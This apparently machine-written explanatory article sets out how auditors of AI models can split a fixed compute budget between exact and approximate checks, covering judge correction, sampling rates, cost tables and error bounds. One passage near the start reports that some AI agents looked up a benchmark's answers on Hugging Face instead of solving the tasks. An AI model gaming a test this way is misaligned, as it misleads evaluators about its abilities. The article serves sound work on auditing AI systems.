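# Spending a fixed compute budget on exact and approximate checks in AI model audits

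## What exact and approximate checks are, and what they cost

An audit of an AI model is an organised attempt to find out what the model can do, whether it behaves harmfully, and sometimes which parts of it produce that behaviour. Developers audit their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent evaluators also audit them, usually with less money.

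Most audits use three kinds of test. A capability evaluation gives the model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and measures how many it completes. In red-teaming, testers search for harmful behaviour by writing prompts or building situations meant to make the model do things such as help with a crime or deceive its user. Interpretability is the study of the model's internals, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer.

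An exact check is the measurement that an audit treats as the reference value for a stated quantity. Each kind of test has one, but it usually takes too much compute to run throughout the audit. An approximate check is a measurement or prediction that takes less compute and stands in for the exact one, but it may be wrong. A check is exact only for the quantity it measures. Running every task in a benchmark gives the exact score on that benchmark, but the score may still mislead auditors about a model's ability. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help read the logs of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. They found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. An auditor who ran every task without reading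 the logs would have had an exact score but a wrong idea of the agent's ability.

### The exact check and its substitute in each kind of test

Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of about a word or less. An evaluator sets a token budget, the number of tokens a model may use on one task before the run ends. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The exact check in a capability evaluation therefore runs every task several times, with a token budget so large that more tokens would not change the result. Auditors save money by running a subset of the tasks, running each task once, or cutting runs short. Single runs are very common. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, follows the older OSWorld benchmark in running each model once. The paper's guess is that OSWorld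 used single runs because a run could cost thousands of dollars per model, and because the average over more than 300 separate tasks should not move much from one run to the next.

Red-teaming often aims to measure how frequently a model does something harmful. The exact check is to draw a very large number of responses and have a careful judge, either a human expert or a strong model with detailed instructions, score every one. The usual substitute is to draw a few responses per prompt and score them with a judge that uses less compute, so both the sampling and the judging are approximate. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who samples 100 responses has about a 1% chance of seeing it comply at all, and the judge must still recognise it.

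Activation patching is the exact check for many interpretability questions. The auditor runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, replaces one component's activation (the numbers it outputs) in the second run with its activation from the first, and completes the run. If the answer changes, the component plays some part in the behaviour. Each component needs its own rerun, so testing every attention head (a unit that moves information between words) in a network with 32 layers of 32 heads takes 1,024 reruns for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects using a gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if each activation changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every component, so estimating all the effects takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. The estimates are good when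 the output changes in proportion to the activation, but patching often changes activations by too much for this to hold.

### Bias, variance and false negatives

The error of an estimate has two parts, variance and bias. Variance is how much the estimate would change from one batch of runs to another. Bias is error that shifts every batch's estimate in the same direction.

A hypothetical model solves 40% of the tasks in a large collection when it has a generous token budget, but 25% when the auditor cuts its runs short. If the auditor makes 100 short runs on different tasks, the result will land near 25%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the quantity being estimated in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study, then runs from about 17% to 33%.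 With 10,000 short runs, the interval narrows to between 24.2% and 25.8%. Neither interval contains 40%, and the second is more misleading in practice because it looks so precise, even though it estimates only the success rate of short runs. Adding more short runs reduces the variance but not the bias, which is the 15-point gap between the two success rates.

AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which introduces a tool for ending evaluations early, makes the same distinction in practical terms. Repeats average out the randomness between runs, but fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do. The shortfall is larger for newer models, so the bias also distorts comparisons between old and new models. Removing the bias takes a lot of compute, since some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

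Besides getting averages wrong, an approximate check can produce false negatives, which are cases that matter but that it scores as unimportant or safe. Repeating the check does little to fix these errors either. An approximate judge that counts any answer opening with an apology as a refusal will make the same mistake on the thousandth such answer, and recomputing a gradient on the same two prompts gives the same result.

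False negatives are also harder to discover than false alarms. An auditor who follows up every alarm with an exact check will find the false ones, but nobody rechecks a case that scored as safe. The same asymmetry appears in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), which studies robustness rather than harm by searching for simulated users who make agents fail at ordinary tasks. The search took about 32,611 runs, and measurement on held-out tasks took another 18,986. To save money, a judge checked whether the task was still intact only in failed runs that were candidates for selection. This check can remove spurious failures, but it can't recover a failure that the first scoring counted as a success.

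### What evaluations cost in late 2026

Published evaluation costs are hard to compare because "one evaluation" may mean one model on one benchmark or nine models on nine benchmarks. The best-known figure is the $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers coding, web navigation, science and customer service. An auditor testing a single model pays far less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 for running one agent through eight of the HAL benchmarks.

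*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether an agent can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, estimates that testing one agent this way costs about $9,500. The agent's model use accounts for $8,000 of that, or $400 a paper, and grading accounts for another $1,320.

The newest benchmarks cost more per run than HAL did. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 341 tasks that required writing machine-checked proofs of advanced mathematics, with a ceiling of $200 a task. *Video2World* (2026) tests coding agents that turn videos into interactive simulations, and *EarthVerse* (2026) tests agents on earth science and natural hazards. In the table, the costs per run for the first four rows are simple averages, and those for *EarthVerse* are calculated from its tokens per task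 and list prices.

| Evaluation | What the cost includes | Total | Per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, Kapoor and colleagues | 9 models, 9 benchmarks, 21,730 runs | about $40,000 | $1.84 |
| PaperBench, costed in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* | 1 agent, 20 papers, grading and GPU time | about $9,500 | $475 |
| AutoformBench, Arnal and colleagues | 9 models, 341 tasks, 3,069 runs | $125,606 | $41 |
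| *Video2World* | 9 methods, 222 tasks; a further 1,044 agent-hours and 286 GPU-hours | about $9,700 | $4.85 |
| *EarthVerse* | 1 model, the whole benchmark | $43 to $3,272 | $0.11 to $8.08 |

The spread in the last row comes from differences between the models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the cheapest and Claude Fable 5 the most expensive, and price per token explains more of the gap than the number of tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash used more than twice as many tokens per task as Fable 5 but cost $44 in total. Someone choosing a model to deploy can pick a cheaper one, but an auditor has to accept the price of the model under test. The auditor can only change the number of runs, their length and the quality of the judging.

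Unsuccessful runs accounted for 61.8% of spending in the AutoformBench campaign. They cost about $57 on average, compared with $28 for successful runs, because an agent that is making no progress tends to keep going. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost almost $30,000. A lower limit on each run would have saved some of this money but might have cut off runs that were about to succeed.

These totals mostly cover single runs. With eight repeats, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calculates, HAL would cost about $320,000 and one agent's PaperBench evaluation more than $75,000. At the same multiplier, AutoformBench would cost about $1 million. Arnal and colleagues instead ran a panel of 72 tasks three times with two of the models. For each model, 69 tasks had the same outcome in all three runs, so repeating everything eight times would have added very little information there.

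Results differ on other benchmarks. The survey cites a result from τ-bench, a customer-service test, in which an agent scored 60% on a single run but 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. The 25% is the exact value of a different quantity, consistency, which can't be measured by running more tasks once each. Whether repeats are worth the compute depends on how much a model's results vary between runs and on whether the audit is meant to measure single-run success or consistency.

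The cost of grading depends on the judge. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that human experts need dozens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission, at a cost of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's o3-mini does it for $66. *PaperBench* gives that judge an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken positives. GPT-4o-mini costs $8 and scores 0.59. A more expensive judge is not always better, since o1-mini costs $72 and scores 0.78. The o3-mini judge is an approximate check if the audit takes human grading as its reference, but it could serve as the exact check in an audit that uses GPT-4o-mini for most cases.

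Any dollar figure here may overstate the actual cost, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, and some published costs don't account for that discount. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) includes a 50-task coding run with a published cost of $489.29 and a reconstructed cost of $41.76. At the reconstructed cost, an auditor who budgeted the published amount for one run could have paid for eleven.

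Prices also fall quickly. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold per year. Matching the 2025 HAL scores should now be far cheaper. Auditors keep little of that saving, because they have to test the newest models on tasks hard enough to challenge them, and an average AutoformBench run cost 22 times as much as an average HAL run.

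### The budget problem stated formally

Let θ be the quantity the audit wants, such as the success rate with a generous token budget, and let θ̂ be the audit's estimate of it. The auditor makes n_a approximate checks at a cost of c_a each and n_e exact checks at c_e each, after paying c_0 for set-up. With a total budget B, the problem is

$$\min_{n_a,\,n_e}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_0+c_a n_a+c_e n_e\le B,$$

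where the expected squared error splits into the two parts described above:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big]=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Squared error suits an audit that reports a number. If the audit ends in a verdict, such as whether a model crosses a danger threshold, minimising the chance of a wrong verdict makes more sense, perhaps with a heavier penalty for passing a dangerous model than for holding back a safe one.

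To apply the formula to the invented model, suppose a long run costs $40, a short run costs $1, and the auditor has $2,000 to spend and no set-up cost. Fifty long runs have no bias and a standard error of 6.9 points. Two thousand short runs have a standard error of only 1 point but a bias of 15 points, so their typical error is 15 points and the long runs are much more accurate. If cutting runs short lowered the success rate by just 3 points, the typical error of the short runs would fall to 3.2 points, less than half that of the long ones. With a budget of $200,000, however, the long runs would again be more accurate, because the auditor could afford 5,000 of them, with a standard error of 0.7 points, while the short runs would still have a bias of 3 points.

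The auditor in this example needs to know the bias in order to choose, and can't estimate it from approximate runs alone. Estimating it requires exact checks on some of the same cases, which give the residual, the exact value minus the approximate value, for each case. This is why the best plan often mixes the two kinds of check. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studies such mixtures for any pair of a weaker rater and a stronger one that is more accurate but uses more resources, including pairs in which both are models. In its experiments, whether mixing beats using the stronger rater alone depends on how large the weaker rater's errors are, how much the stronger rater's ratings vary from case to case, and how unevenly the errors fall. Large errors make the weaker rater's ratings nearly useless. If the stronger rater's ratings hardly vary, a few are enough to estimate the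 average, so mixing saves little. Uneven errors help, provided the auditor can predict where they are likely to be, because the auditor can then run exact checks on those cases.

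## How to split a budget between a cheap score on every case and an exact check on some

An auditor who mixes the two kinds of check wants the low price of the approximate one without its bias. Write H for the exact value of a case and G for the approximate value. If the audit measures how often a model helps with dangerous requests, H could be an expert's verdict on a response (1 if the response helped, 0 if it didn't) and G a small model's verdict on the same response. The auditor computes G for all n_a cases, then selects some of them at random for the exact check, giving case i a selection probability π_i. The corrected estimator is

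$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i=1}^{n_a}\Big[G_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(H_i-G_i)\Big],$$

where ξ_i is 1 if the auditor checked case i exactly and 0 otherwise. The first term is the cheap score, and the second adds the residual of each sampled case, scaled up to stand for the cases that nobody checked. At a selection probability of 5%, each sampled residual counts 20 times.

The average value of ξ_i/π_i is 1, so the average value of the bracket is G + (H − G), which is H. G cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased however bad G is. Suppose the small model labels every response as harmful when only 40% are. The average of G is 1, the residual is −1 on the 60% of harmless responses, and the estimate centres on 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A bad judge increases the variance instead. The argument holds only if the auditor selects cases for exact checks at random and gives every case some chance of selection.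 If the auditor picks the cases that look interesting, their residuals no longer represent the rest.

Survey statisticians in the 1930s called this method double sampling. They measured something cheap on a large sample and the expensive quantity on a small part of it. In computer simulation, the quantity that takes less compute is called a control variate. Machine learning researchers now call the method prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 framework that combines a few trusted observations with many model predictions.

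### The best fixed rate

The simplest design gives every case the same selection probability p. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues derive the value of p that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget. Let MSE be the average squared residual, E[(H − G)²]. The variance of the corrected estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{n_a}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(H)-\mathrm{MSE}+\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{p}\Big].$$

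Each case costs c_a for the cheap score plus, on average, p·c_e for the exact check, so a budget B covers B/(c_a + p·c_e) cases. Putting this in place of n_a gives a variance of

$$\frac{1}{B}\,(c_a+p\,c_e)\Big[\mathrm{Var}(H)-\mathrm{MSE}+\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{p}\Big].$$

After multiplying out, only two terms depend on p. One is p·c_e·(Var(H) − MSE), which grows with p because exact checks use up money that could have covered more cases. The other is c_a·MSE/p, which shrinks with p because more exact checks pin down the correction better. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, so

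$$p^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_a}{c_e}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)-\mathrm{MSE}}}.$$

If the cheap score takes a hundredth of the compute of an exact check, Var(H) is 0.25 and MSE is 0.05, the exact-check rate is √(0.01 × 0.05/0.20), or 5%. For pass/fail verdicts, this variance and MSE correspond to a model that passes half the time and a judge that is wrong on 5% of cases. A budget worth 1,000 exact checks then covers about 16,700 cases, of which about 830 get an exact check. The standard error is 0.0085, compared with 0.016 if the auditor uses the whole budget on exact checks. Exact checks alone would need a budget about 3.5 times as large to reach a standard error of 0.0085.

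A judge that is wrong on 20% of cases helps far less. The best share of cases to check exactly rises to 20%, and the variance falls by only about 12% compared with exact checks alone. The auditor can avoid some of this loss by counting the judge's "pass" as 0.8 and its "fail" as 0.2, to match its accuracy. This lowers the judge's mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.16 and more than doubles the reduction in variance.

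| Plan, for a budget worth 1,000 exact checks | Exact-check rate | Cases scored | Exact checks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checks only | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0158 |
| Judge wrong on 5% of cases | 5% | 16,667 | 833 | 0.0085 |
| Judge wrong on 20% | 20% | 4,762 | 952 | 0.0148 |
| Judge wrong on 20%, recalibrated | 13% | 6,977 | 930 | 0.0136 |

The formula stops applying once the MSE is at least c_e/(c_e + c_a) times Var(H), because p* reaches 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues then set the rate to 1. G is irrelevant when every case gets an exact check, so the auditor should drop the approximate check.

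This threshold is a little generous to the cheap check, because it compares p* with a plan that still pays for G on every case. An auditor who drops the cheap check saves that money too. Comparing the mixed plan with a budget spent purely on exact checks gives a stricter condition, that mixing helps only if

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}<\Big(\frac{c_e-c_a}{c_e+c_a}\Big)^2.$$

When the approximate check uses 1% as much compute as the exact one, the two thresholds are close, at 99% and 96% of Var(H). When it uses half as much, they are 67% and 11%. A judge that uses a moderate amount of compute therefore has to be very accurate to be worth using, while one that uses almost none is worth keeping even when it is inaccurate.

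### Checking uncertain cases more often

A fixed rate spends as much on cases where the judge is almost certainly right as on cases where it is guessing. An active rule lets the selection probability depend on the case. Let u(x) be the expected squared residual of a case with features x. Checking such cases with probability π(x) costs money in proportion to π(x) and adds variance in proportion to u(x)/π(x). The best trade-off makes π(x) proportional to √u(x), the typical size of the residual. When no probability would exceed 1, the rule is the fixed-rate formula with u(x) in place of the MSE in the numerator:

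$$\pi(x)=\sqrt{\frac{c_a}{c_e}\cdot\frac{u(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)-\mathrm{MSE}}}.$$

Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of the easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, and on 41% of the hard ones, so its overall error rate is still 5%. Under the rule, we run exact checks on about 2% of the easy cases and 14% of the hard ones. The same budget now covers about 22,500 cases with 775 exact checks, and the standard error falls from 0.0085 to 0.0063.

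The auditor always runs the exact check when the formula gives a probability above 1, and finds the best cut-off for these most uncertain cases with a simple search over possible values. In the example, no pass/fail case can be uncertain enough to reach the cut-off, because the judge is so accurate and uses so little compute. The cut-off matters when the judge uses more compute, when residuals can be very large, or when the judge is poor overall. In simulations with pass/fail outcomes, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that active sampling could help if the errors were uneven enough, even when the MSE was larger than Var(H) and the best fixed rate was therefore 100%.

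The main test on real data estimated how often GPT-4 answers people's questions better than Claude 2.1, using 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. The exact check was the majority of ten verdicts by another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, five with the answers in each order. The approximate check was a small Gemma model, fine-tuned on comparisons between other models to predict Gemini's verdict. Gemma's predicted probability, G, was also used to calculate the uncertainty, G(1 − G), which equals the expected squared residual if the probabilities are accurate. With the rule's settings taken from the other comparisons, the active design needed about 40% of the budget required by exact checks alone to reach a typical error of 5 percentage points.

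On this data, the active rule was only slightly better than the fixed rate because the estimated uncertainty varied little between cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues then built a second dataset from the quarter of cases with the lowest estimated uncertainty and the quarter with the highest. On that dataset, the active rule clearly beat the fixed rate and needed about half the budget required by exact checks alone. This shows that the rule works when difficulty varies, but an auditor can't assume that cases will divide so sharply into easy and hard.

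A new audit often has no earlier comparisons from which to take Var(H), the MSE and the uncertainties. The paper's alternative is a pilot, or burn-in, of 200 cases that all get an exact check. The auditor estimates the settings from the pilot, applies the rule to the remaining budget, and averages the pilot's result with the later one, giving more weight to the more precise of the two.

The precision an audit needs determines whether a pilot of that size is practical. Estimating a win rate to within 5 points takes at most 100 exact checks, so a 200-case pilot would use more checks than the estimate itself, and the audit could reach the 40% figure only with settings from elsewhere. With the budget of 1,000 exact checks in the example above, a pilot of 200 raises the fixed-rate standard error only from 0.0085 to about 0.0092, if it estimates the settings well. In the paper's experiments, the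 pilot version brought smaller but consistent gains, though the graphs count only the budget used after the pilot.

The paper also compares the active rule with an oracle policy, which sets u(x) to the true squared residual of each case. Auditors couldn't use the oracle, since finding the residual requires the exact check, but it shows how much they could gain from better uncertainty estimates. The oracle often did much better than the active rule. This happened on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, where the active rule did only about as well as the fixed rate. On Seahorse, a set of human ratings of summaries, even the oracle gained little because the judge was weak on all the cases.

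Poor uncertainty estimates don't bias the result, but they can raise its variance. Overconfidence is the dangerous mistake, because if the rule gives a case a 1% chance of an exact check and the judge is wrong on it, the residual counts 100 times when that case is checked. An auditor can guard against this by setting a minimum selection probability, though this wastes some checks on easy cases. Since the fixed rate beat exact-only evaluation in every experiment, it is the safer starting point when nobody has tested the judge's confidence.

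### Strata with different costs

The rules so far assume that every exact check costs the same. In practice a long agent run may cost many times as much as a short answer. The classical solution, which bears the name of the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides the cases into strata and gives each a sample size of

$$n_s\propto\frac{W_s\,\sigma_s}{\sqrt{c_s}},$$

where W_s is the stratum's share of all cases, σ_s is the standard deviation within it and c_s is the cost of one exact check. The formula comes from minimising the variance of the overall average, Σ W_s²σ_s²/n_s, for a fixed total cost Σ c_s n_s. If the auditor already has a cheap score for every case, σ_s is the standard deviation of the residuals, since only the residuals remain uncertain. A stratum full of failures needs few exact checks if the judge identifies them reliably.

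Suppose 80% of an audit's cases are short questions that cost $1 each to check and have a residual standard deviation of 0.2. The other 20% are agent tasks that cost $16 each and have a residual standard deviation of 0.4. The weights are 0.8 × 0.2/1 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.4/4 = 0.02, so the auditor should check eight questions for every agent task. A $480 budget covers 160 questions and 20 agent tasks, with two-thirds of the money still going to agent tasks. An auditor who ignored cost would check two questions for every agent task and get a 50% higher variance for the same money.

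The active rule follows the same principle but treats each case as its own stratum. Grouping cases into strata is cruder but needs less information, because a pilot can estimate a few standard deviations more easily than an uncertainty for every case. Benchmark designers can apply the rule to groups of tasks, but the rule can't divide a budget between a capability test and a red-teaming exercise, for example, because their results don't average into a single number.

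### The factor-of-two limit

All these savings depend on how much the cheap score has to do with the exact one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how far any correction method can go. They consider pass/fail scores, a random sample of exact checks, and as many free verdicts from a judge as the auditor likes. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the exact one, no unbiased estimate can do better than multiplying the number of exact checks by

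$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The fixed-rate formula leads to the same limit. As the compute needed for the judge's score approaches zero, the saving approaches Var(H)/MSE, and the best recalibration of the judge lowers the MSE to Var(H) × (1 − ρ²). The auditor still needs exact checks to measure the part of H that the judge can't predict, however many of the judge's verdicts they add.

Their best-known result adds a condition on agreement, the share of cases in which the judge and the exact check give the same verdict. If agreement is at least 0.5 but no higher than b, the share of cases the evaluated model truly passes, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the limit is 2. The judge can then at best double the value of the exact checks, hence the paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data".

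Suppose, for example, that a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge agrees with the exact check on 90% of them. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model. In the best case, it flags all 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct ones. Half of its flags are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and the estimate is as precise as one from 1.8 times as many exact checks alone. The gain is smaller if the judge's mistakes are distributed differently. Without recalibration, its verdicts would not help at all under the fixed-rate rule, because their MSE of 0.10 is larger than Var(H), which is 0.09.

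The condition is easy to meet in safety audits. If a model responds safely in 99.5% of cases, a judge needs more than 99.5% agreement for the limit not to apply. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful. Dorner and colleagues show that at any agreement rate below 100%, a judge can have no average bias and still save nothing, because the auditor doesn't know that the bias is zero and has to estimate it. With 85% agreement, the bias could be as much as 15 points in either direction.

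Judges can also reverse a ranking. A model that grades answers by comparing them with its own will mark down correct answers to questions it got wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on two-choice questions, such a judge will rank a set of models in reverse order of accuracy if each model correctly answers every question the judge gets right, because the better models then disagree with the judge more often.

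They measured the largest possible savings factor with models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Replacing pass/fail verdicts with the probability that the judge assigned to an answer always raised the factor, to slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, a model only 5% less accurate.

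The larger savings in the earlier examples don't contradict the theorem. The judge that is wrong on 5% of cases has 95% agreement on a model that passes 50% of the time, so the theorem's condition fails by a wide margin. The judge's ρ² is 0.81, which allows a saving of up to 5.3-fold. The example's saving is only 3.5-fold because the judge's scores also use some of the budget. In general, if a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to 2/ε. The Chatbot Arena experiment saved about 2.5-fold, but its small model had learned to imitate the model that supplied the exact verdicts. A human expert's verdicts would probably have been harder to predict.

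Auditors can therefore expect a judge to cut the number of exact checks they need by more than half when judging is much easier than the task, as when the judge only has to see whether an agent deleted a file. Active or stratified sampling can also help, since the theorem assumes that every case is equally likely to get an exact check. In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, though, adding a judge to stratified sampling rarely cut that number by more than half for the strongest models.

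### Learning a correction that several systems can share

The corrected estimator needs new exact checks for every system under test. An audit that compares five versions of a model could save money by learning the judge's errors only once. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small set of exact checks on one system to fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the expected exact score, then applies that curve to the other systems. The paper tests the method on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems. GPT-5 serves as the exact check, and GPT-4.1 nano, at a sixteenth of the price, serves as the judge.

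Their rule for dividing the money treats the variance as the sum of two parts. One comes from having only n judged cases and the other from fitting the curve to only m exact checks:

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{cal}}^2}{m},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad\frac{m}{n}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{cal}}}{\sigma_{\text{eval}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_a}{c_e}}.$$

This has the form of Neyman's rule, with the judged cases and the exact checks as the two strata. It is also nearly the same as the best fixed rate. For a well-calibrated score, σ_eval² is Var(H) − MSE and σ_cal² is approximately the MSE, and substituting these gives the formula for p*.

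With exact checks on 5% of cases, the method ordered 99% of pairs of systems correctly, using a fourteenth of the compute needed to check every response from every system exactly. Per prompt, exact scores for all five systems take as much compute as 80 judge scores, while five judge scores plus an exact check on 5% of one system's responses take as much as 5.8. A modest random sample of exact checks would also have used much less compute than checking everything, so the factor of 14 is not comparable with the factor of two, which compares methods at equal precision. The ranking was also fairly easy, since the uncorrected judge already ordered 91% of pairs correctly, averaged over all budgets, against 94% for the best corrected version.

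The correction mattered much more for the scores. None of the raw judge's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value, while about 95% of the corrected ones did. A 5% exact-check rate was probably too low for estimating scores. At that rate, with 1,000 prompts, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the variance. Given that share, the allocation formula gives a rate nearer 17% for an auditor evaluating a single system.

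Using one curve for several systems assumes that the judge errs in the same way on each of them. Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing this with 50 to 200 exact checks per system. Three of the four other systems passed. The fourth was instructed to confuse and mislead its users, and the curve overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Auditors look for this kind of system, so they have good reason to run the test. Similarly, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065.

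### Correcting by the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and their correction works for judges too. A judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly passing cases that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of truly failing cases that it fails. If the judge passes a share p̂ of all cases, the corrected pass rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

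If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 60% of cases, the implied true pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. The auditor has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from exact checks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates.

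Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies every error in the estimated rates. Suppose the auditor has 200 exact checks, half on passing and half on failing cases, and unlimited verdicts from this judge. The pass rate corrected by error rates then has a standard error of 4.6 points. Averaging 200 random exact checks without the judge would give 3.5 points, and the corrected estimator with a recalibrated judge would give 2.8. Correcting by error rates does worse because it uses the exact checks only to learn about the judge and discards their information about the pass rate.

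Lee and colleagues work out when their method beats exact checks alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case of a true rate near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test of instruction-following.

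They also show how to divide the exact checks between failing and passing cases. If the judge makes few errors, the number of checks on failing cases should be about (1/p̂ − 1)√κ times the number on passing cases, where κ is the judge's error rate on failing cases divided by its error rate on passing ones. A pilot of ten cases of each type gives a first estimate of κ. The auditor needs cases whose true label is already known, such as responses that testers wrote to be harmful.

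Because the correction by error rates discards information about the pass rate, it stays valid when the exact checks come from cases with a different pass rate, provided the judge's error rates are the same there. For example, an auditor might have labelled responses from last year's model, which failed far more often than this year's. Landesberg and Narayan tested this by changing the share of passing cases in the exact checks while the true rate stayed near 51%. With shares of 30% and 70%, their own method was off by 14 points in opposite directions, while the correction by error rates was off by less than 1 point on average. When the share matched the true rate, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the correction by error rates.

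An auditor should therefore prefer the corrected estimator if they can draw exact checks at random from the current cases, and the correction by error rates if they have to rely on old labels. Old labels are still risky with this correction, because a judge's error rates can change with the kind of response. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, with a stratified version for judges that are more reliable on some kinds of output than others.

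## Using a random validation sample to bound the error of an approximation

The corrected estimator uses random exact checks to remove an approximate score's average error. An auditor can use the same kind of sample to find out how wrong the score is. This matters when the audit relies on the score's individual verdicts, for example to decide which transcripts humans can skip.

The auditor first fixes the approximate check, which consists of the judge model and its version, the prompt, and the score at which a response counts as harmful. They then list the cases that the claim will cover. If the claim is about false negatives, the list should contain only cases that the approximate check scored as safe. The auditor draws a validation sample from the list with a random number generator and runs the exact check on every case in the sample, including those that look obvious. The differences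 between the exact and approximate results give a bound on the approximation's error that holds with a stated confidence, usually 95%.

### Why a judge's verdicts can't reveal its bias

It would take less compute to look for a judge's bias in its own verdicts. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can't work for one common design, in which a judge compares pairs of answers and may favour elaborate ones. In the standard model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer a to answer b are

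$$\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa,$$

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the strength of the bias, and κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. Adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged. A biased judge therefore gives the same verdicts as an unbiased judge reading elaborate answers that really are better.

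In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data favoured no particular value of c, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Statistical corrections for length produce a number only because they assume that elaboration is unrelated to quality. Correcting for length helped five low-cost judges find the best answers in a test designed to make that assumption true. It made the results worse on SummEval, a set of human-scored summaries in which longer summaries tended to be better.

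The auditor can get the missing information by writing each answer in both a terse and an elaborate version, so that differences in quality don't affect the comparison. They can also collect a small validation sample of trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with the sample at least as well as the raw judge's do.

### Two bounds

If an approximation is wrong on a share p of all cases, the chance that n random exact checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, this chance is 4.9%, so an auditor who finds no errors in 300 random checks can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, n clean checks give a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean checks. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

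The number n must count independent draws. Xu and colleagues tested their rule for when to apply the correction on 6,000 decisions, each with at least ten trusted verdicts, and the rule never applied the correction where it would do harm. If the decisions were independent, this would bound the failure rate at 0.05%. But they came from only 60 pools of answers, each reused 100 times, so Xu and colleagues report a bound of 6%. Similarly, an auditor who samples 30 tasks and runs each ten times has 30 independent draws for a claim about tasks in general.

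For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean residual. If every residual lies between −1 and 1, the probability that the sample mean differs from the mean over all cases by t or more is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n t^2}{2}\right).$$

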